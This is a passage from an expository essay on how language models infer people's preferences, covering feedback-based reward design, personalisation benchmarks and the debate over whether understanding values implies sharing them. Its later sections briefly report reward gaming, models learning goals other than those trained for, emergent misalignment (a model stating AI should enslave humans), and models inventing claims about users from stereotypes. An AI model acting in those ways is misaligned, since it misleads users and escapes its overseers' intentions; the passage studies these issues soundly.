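Without feedback, GPT-4 did better than the standard methods on all seven tasks that were not trivially easy. These scores are for the best of its attempts, so in practice someone would still have to choose among the attempts. Feedback improved the results substantially on some tasks and only slightly on others.

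This is a clear case of prior knowledge replacing thousands of examples. But the knowledge is about physics and programming, and the prompt states the goal in words, so the system had little to infer about a person. It had more to infer in another task, where a volunteer in Yu and colleagues' study used the method to teach a humanoid to jump "like a real human". In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that bent both legs but never left the ground over one that hopped by lifting a leg. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback, so the volunteer had taught the system a preference that most people share.

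### People who don't fit the pattern

If models can infer preferences from a few examples because they have a prior about people, that prior should help with typical users and hinder with unusual ones. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), one of the recent benchmarks that test this, had models infer preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in past conversations. Versions of GPT-5 were right 40% to 55% of the time. Across all the models tested, which also included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, accuracy fell when a preference ran against the stereotype for that kind of user. *PersonaMem-v2* interprets this as reliance on population priors.

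The result is in the direction the Bayesian account predicts, but a model that ignored the conversations and guessed from the stereotype would show the same gap. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure how quickly accuracy rises with more evidence for each kind of user. Accuracy also fell for preferences that changed over time and when models had to work out whose preference a conversation had mentioned, so some of the difficulty lies in keeping track of information. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and a newer one might use the evidence better.

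Another benchmark, *APM* (2026), prevents models from relying on stereotypes. Its users have a history of conversations and unstated preferences about style, such as tone and length, and a random rule links their attributes to those preferences. Assuming that lawyers want formal answers therefore doesn't help a model on average, and it can succeed only by learning from the user. The design also guards against long, polite answers scoring well with a judge regardless of the user.

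This control could test Kwon and colleagues' explanation. Researchers could give the same model two groups of users, one whose preferences follow realistic patterns and one whose preferences follow *APM*'s random rule, and count how many conversations it needs for each. The difference would show how much of the model's few-shot learning depends on expectations about people. If there were no difference, ordinary in-context learning would be enough to explain the results.

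A strong prior can also lead a model to make things up about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines this with 150 user profiles that contain very little evidence. A third fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, a third defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rest are neutral. Twelve models wrote personalised answers, and the evaluation covers 143,616 claims about the users. Comparing the three groups can separate guesses that reflect real statistics from guesses with no support. An accurate prior could produce only the first kind, and even those guesses are wrong for users who defy the stereotype.

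### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Researchers disagree about how much it should reassure people worried about advanced AI if language models understand fairly well what people want. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned that human values are too complex to write down, and that a powerful system given an approximate formula would pursue something nobody wanted. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that there was now less reason for this worry. He argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people, so its judgements could serve as the specification that nobody had managed to write. He claimed only that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, not that alignment was solved.

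Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values but pursue something else. Rob Bensinger had made this point in the title of a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. On this view, a model's good answers to moral questions show what it can predict, and the hard part is making its own goals match human values.

The two sides are partly discussing different things. Barnett's argument is about a judgement that people can consult and use, and Kwon and colleagues' proxy reward is a small working example of one. It is also about values that most people share, so the models' poor record with unusual individuals is weaker evidence against it.

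A judgement that is usually right may still not be good enough to train on, as Kwon and colleagues found with GPT-2's labels. A more capable agent would be better at finding the cases where its judge is wrong. Even an agent trained on a perfect reward could learn a different goal that earns the same reward during training.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point to a result that supports the reply to Barnett. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and the model then produced statements that AI should enslave humans. Few people would draw that lesson from examples of bad code. Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast this with the reasonable explanations that language models produce when asked in words why somebody made a choice. A model's ability to describe people in words does not automatically determine what it learns from further training. Wojtowicz and colleagues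 suggest using directions like theirs to constrain the fine-tuning of a language model, but so far they have tested these directions only on logistic regressions with ten weights.
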